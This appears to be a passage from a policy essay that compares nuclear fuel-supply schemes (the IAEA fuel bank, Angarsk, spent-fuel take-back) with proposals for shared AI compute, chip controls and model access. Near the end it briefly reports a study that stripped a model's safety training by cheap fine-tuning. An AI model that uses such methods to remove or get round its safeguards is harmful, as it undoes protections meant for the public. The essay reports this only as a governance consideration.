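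There is little evidence that fuel reserves changed the decisions of Bunn's undecided countries. Kazakhstan said it no longer wanted an enrichment plant after joining the Angarsk centre, but joining gave it part-ownership, which a fuel bank does not offer. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States that opened the way to American nuclear trade. The Emirates had pledged money for the IAEA's fuel bank, but the agency's board had not yet approved it at the time.

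Many of the intended customers disliked the idea from the start. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, pointed out that a fuel bank is worth less if suppliers can deny access to it. This objection applies much more to the American reserve than to the IAEA bank, because the IAEA owns its stock and refused to make access depend on suppliers' consent. India reportedly led resistance to the proposals at the IAEA in 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it could not have used the bank under the terms the board later adopted.

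Other critics objected to dividing the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Pedro Raul Villagra-Delgado of Argentina told the workshop that the NPT had already created two classes of state and that no new system should repeat that. He thought that making access to fuel depend on renouncing enrichment could itself breach the treaty and would look like an attempt to form a cartel. Dos Santos Guimarães compared the offer to an eighteenth-century agreement under which Portugal exchanged wine and olives for British manufactured goods, and blamed that agreement for Portugal's underdevelopment. Both were speaking personally, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all defended the right to enrich. NTI answers that participation in the IAEA bank is voluntary and that all member states keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy. This answers the charge of discrimination well, but it also means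 that the bank requires nothing of its customers in return.

The National Academies thought the debate might even have done harm, writing that discussion of restricting enrichment had prompted more countries to declare an interest in it. They did not name the countries or separate this effect from the general enthusiasm for nuclear power at the time. The effect is plausible, though, because a government that expects the list of permitted enrichers to close has a reason to join it early, even if it has no immediate plan to build a plant.

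The committees argued, against those who thought guarantees pointless, that a credible offer of fuel on attractive terms takes away the excuse that a country needs its own plant for security of supply. If a country refuses the offer and builds a plant anyway, other governments have more reason to ask why. The committees added that a refusal does not prove an interest in weapons. Their Finding 2d weakens the argument further, because a country that wants profit or prestige will refuse as readily as one that wants a bomb. The offer also has to be credible to the country concerned, and Iran could cite its experience with Eurodif as a reason for doubt.

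### Taking back spent fuel

According to Finding 5, a promise to take the fuel away after use is a much stronger incentive. Countries could already buy fresh fuel easily, but almost none had anywhere to put spent fuel permanently. Even a country with a single reactor faced the cost and political trouble of building its own repository. Chang-Kook Yang of South Korea called spent fuel "a headache" and said that finding a site even for low-level waste had taken 20 years. The Bulgarian speaker said his country would be very interested in an international centre for spent fuel.

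Taking back spent fuel would also remove its plutonium from the customer's territory and give the customer much less reason to build a reprocessing plant. The National Academies put the cost of taking fuel back for long-term storage at roughly 10 percent of the cost of fresh fuel, or 1 to 2 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Customers might pay far more. People in the industry had discussed take-back prices of $1,000 to $1,500 per kilogram, when fresh fuel cost $1,500 to $3,000, so a host willing to store the fuel could make a large profit.

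Few countries were willing to take foreign spent fuel. Russia was the only country leasing fuel in this way, and the committees thought the United States and most other countries were unlikely to overcome public opposition to foreign nuclear waste within the next few decades. In Recommendation 5, they therefore proposed that Russia and the United States guarantee fuel for the lifetime of a newcomer's reactors, with the spent fuel going to Russia for the time being.

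Iran also shows the limits of this incentive. Russia supplied the Bushehr reactor on condition that Iran return the spent fuel, which relieved Iran of the waste, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Take-back might still have persuaded a country that was undecided about enrichment and worried about its waste, but few suppliers could offer it.

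## How far the nuclear schemes carry over to AI compute

Writers who apply nuclear history to AI mostly draw on the IAEA's inspections or the NPT, and seldom on the shared supply of fuel. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, uses the agency's inspections, cameras and material accounts as a model for checking who trains large AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. It covers the IAEA, the NPT and the failed Baruch Plan but mentions no fuel bank.

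### Three proposals and their precedents

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries that cannot build their own. As precedents for an international body that holds a powerful technology, it cites the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, which American planners proposed after the Second World War. The two have little in common, since the Authority would have owned the dangerous plants, whereas the bank owns 90 tonnes of finished low-enriched uranium and no enrichment technology.

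More tentatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to the Collaborative's AI to countries that accept stricter regulation or limit their military use of AI. The fuel bank is a poor precedent for that bargain, because the IAEA's board dropped the condition that customers must not enrich uranium. Angarsk is a much closer precedent, because its members promise not to develop enrichment.

Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safety standards. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to jointly fund and carry out the largest training runs. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model for this than the usual one,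 the European physics laboratory CERN, because CERN's work has too little military value. The F-35 partners joined at three levels, which determined how much technology they received and how soon they got their aircraft. Urenco is another candidate, since its member governments also share a costly technology with military uses.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, without the United States or China. Its precedents are CERN, Airbus, the ITER fusion project, the satellite organization Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. It mentions nuclear technology only as an example of technology that states refuse to export. But the motive for the proposal is close to that of Urenco's founders, who also wanted to depend less on an American supplier.

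### Sharing the machine or sharing its product

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with uranium in an appendix. Just as mills and enrichment plants turn ore into fuel or bomb material, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them. The accompanying diagram puts chips in the place of uranium, but a footnote corrects this because the material being processed is data, which makes a chip more like a centrifuge and a data centre like an enrichment plant.

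An important difference for pooled compute is that the nuclear fuel schemes supply material, not use of the machines that make it. Members of the Angarsk centre can count on enriched uranium but do not run the centrifuges, and a customer of the IAEA's fuel bank would receive low-enriched uranium. A country with an allocation in a shared data centre would get time on the machines and decide for itself what to make. The nuclear equivalent would be to lend each member the centrifuge cascades for a few weeks a year and let it choose the enrichment level, and none of the fuel schemes offers anything like that.

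Access to a model that someone else hosts is a closer match for reactor fuel. The developer keeps the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the customer sends requests and receives results.

The host of a compute pool could screen what members run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how well this could work. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and they could check customers' identities and stated purposes. Software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer refused by one provider can also split a job among several others.

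The host of a pool controls the machines, so it would find it easier to recognize a training run than an inspector in a foreign data centre would. But it could not tell from that alone what the finished model will be able to do. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure the uranium-235 in a sample, whereas the host might have to examine a member's code and data, which members would be reluctant to show to one another.

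Sastry et al. and Belfield describe a further safeguard, in which chips would start a large job only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. This would give members a veto like the one each government has on Urenco's Joint Committee, and it would make requests for machine time more like orders for an agreed product. However, the chips would need new security features, and Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying treaties is also the least developed. For example, meters built into chips to count their operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Until such hardware exists, offering hosted models to countries the pool's founders do not fully trust is much safer than offering them machine time.

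### Why a stock of chips loses its value

The 90 tonnes of LEU in Kazakhstan would power a reactor for as long today as when the bank opened in 2019. Chips also keep working for years, but newer ones outperform them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hardware costs were falling by about 30 percent a year. According to Ansari, training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months.

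Suppose an international body buys enough chips to complete the largest training run of the day in three months and keeps them for emergencies. If both trends continue, the reserve ages as follows.

| Age of the reserve | Cost of the same computing power bought new, as a share of the original price | Share of the largest current training run the reserve could complete in three months |
|---|---|---|
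| 1 year | 70 percent | 1/4 |
| 3 years | 34 percent | 1/64 |
| 5 years | 17 percent | 1/1,024 |
| 7 years | 8 percent | 1/16,384 |

The IAEA's bank will be seven years old, the age in the last row, in December 2026. Both trends could slow, but even if training compute grew half as fast, a seven-year-old compute reserve could complete less than 1 percent of the largest run.

Keeping chips idle is also expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Leaving such a centre unused for a month would therefore forgo more than donors pledged for the entire fuel bank, and training a frontier model now takes more than 100 megawatts.

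Belfield, by contrast, argues that because chips are "hard to stockpile", a country that stops receiving new ones soon falls behind, so threatening to withhold them is a powerful way to enforce an agreement. That helps suppliers, but their customers cannot protect themselves by building a reserve, as reactor operators can with fuel.

A reserve would be more useful for running existing models than for training new ones. An old chip still runs the same model as fast as it did when new, and Gomes notes that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, a leading system in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. A modest reserve might therefore keep essential public services going during a dispute. For training, members would need a claim on data centres that are already in use and regularly upgraded. This resembles the virtual fuel bank, in which suppliers promise to deliver on request,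 and a supplier's government can likewise stop the delivery.

### Dangerous uses and copied weights

Governments can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no equivalent measure, since a highly capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay, and governments settled on thresholds through long political and technical negotiations. Enriching uranium for ordinary reactor fuel already takes about seven tenths of the separative work needed for a bomb, which supports this objection.

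Still, once governments have agreed on a limit of 20 percent enrichment, an instrument can show whether a sample exceeds it. The limit also stays fixed, because producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes as much separative work now as it did in 1970.

AI regulators have tried to use compute in the same way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper chips. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, so a fixed threshold will start to miss models as capable as those it was written to catch.

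A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Someone who copies them has the finished model and can copy it again, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel and a country that leaves Angarsk takes no centrifuge technology with it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. Knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, and even Khan needed a supply line as well as stolen designs. Someone with copied weights still needs compute to run the model, but far less than it takes to train one.

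Removing a model's safeguards can also take very little work. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning the model on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. By contrast, a country that wants to turn reactor fuel into bomb material still needs an enrichment plant.

A compute pool has to decide how to distribute the models it makes. Abecassis and colleagues leave this to the founding members, who could license a model to each country, run it centrally and give members access, or release it openly. Central hosting would preserve the most useful feature of the fuel schemes, the ability to stop supplying a member that breaks the rules. If each country had its own copy of the weights, the others could expel a member that broke the rules but could not make it give up the model.

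### Is secure access worth more for AI than for fuel?

The National Academies expected fuel guarantees to change countries' incentives only modestly, because reactor fuel was already easy to buy. Advanced compute is much more concentrated. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and that South Korea, Italy and Australia have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation.

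The cost of catching up is rising too. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost almost $21 billion by 2028, up from about $3 billion in 2025. Few countries could keep paying for that on their own, so a credible guarantee of access to compute could be worth much more to them than a guarantee of nuclear fuel.

Governments have also shown they will interrupt access. Ansari records that the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, and Belfield notes that American allies later joined these controls. The terms can change quickly. According to Gomes, the US government issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, with caps on computing power by company and country, and withdrew it in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

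These controls show that the risk is real, but a guarantee copied from the IAEA might not cover them. Fuel guarantees allow refusals on non-proliferation grounds, and a government that restricts AI chips can usually cite security. A compute guarantee would need a much narrower security exception, or an outside judge of when it applies, and a government that regards advanced AI as a strategic asset would be unlikely to accept either.

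Even a pool outside the United States would need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to them. It also assumes that five large European data centres, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, will be ready by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any of them. They favour a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. This coalition would have far more compute, but the United States would be the member most able to cut off the others.

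Chips with built-in controls could make the dependence worse. Belfield suggests that advanced chips might slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed approval from outside. This is meant to make smuggled chips useless, but whoever issues the approvals could also switch off chips that a customer had bought lawfully. The IAEA's staff refused to let suppliers keep a veto over uranium they had sold to the bank. A compute pool would have to insist on the same terms for its chips, or at least require several parties to agree before anyone could switch them off, as Gomes proposes for such controls in general.

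### The case against nuclear models

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. It also argues that governments cannot control any input to AI as they control plutonium and enriched uranium, because smugglers get around the limits on chips, Chinese companies may eventually match today's leading manufacturers, and anyone can copy software. In its view, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models.

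The argument about inputs is the most damaging to Belfield's chip agreement, which works only if countries cannot get what its members withhold. Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By that measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment, at least for now. Models are harder to withhold. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some models with downloadable weights nearly matched the best closed ones in certain capabilities, trailing by only three months. A country that can download such a model has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for a slightly better one.

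These objections are weaker against a scheme that only aims to provide access. A fuel bank does not need to keep uranium from anyone, and a compute pool could be useful even if its members had other sources. The generality of AI strengthens the case for such a pool, since losing access to AI would disrupt much more than a country's electricity. The point about old weapons does not apply either, because the fuel schemes supply power stations, and a country benefits from having more electricity, as it does from having more AI.

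Hatz answers critics of the analogy differently, arguing that a comparison can be valuable because the two cases differ. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to learn why. This is a good reason to study the fuel schemes, but it does not justify copying them. Ho and colleagues cite the fuel bank as an institution to draw inspiration from. Hatz also finds warnings in the nuclear record that do not depend on any likeness between chips and uranium. One comes from Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Argentina and Brazil made a similar complaint about fuel guarantees sixty years later, and countries without advanced chips could make it about a compute pool whose owners keep the technology to themselves.
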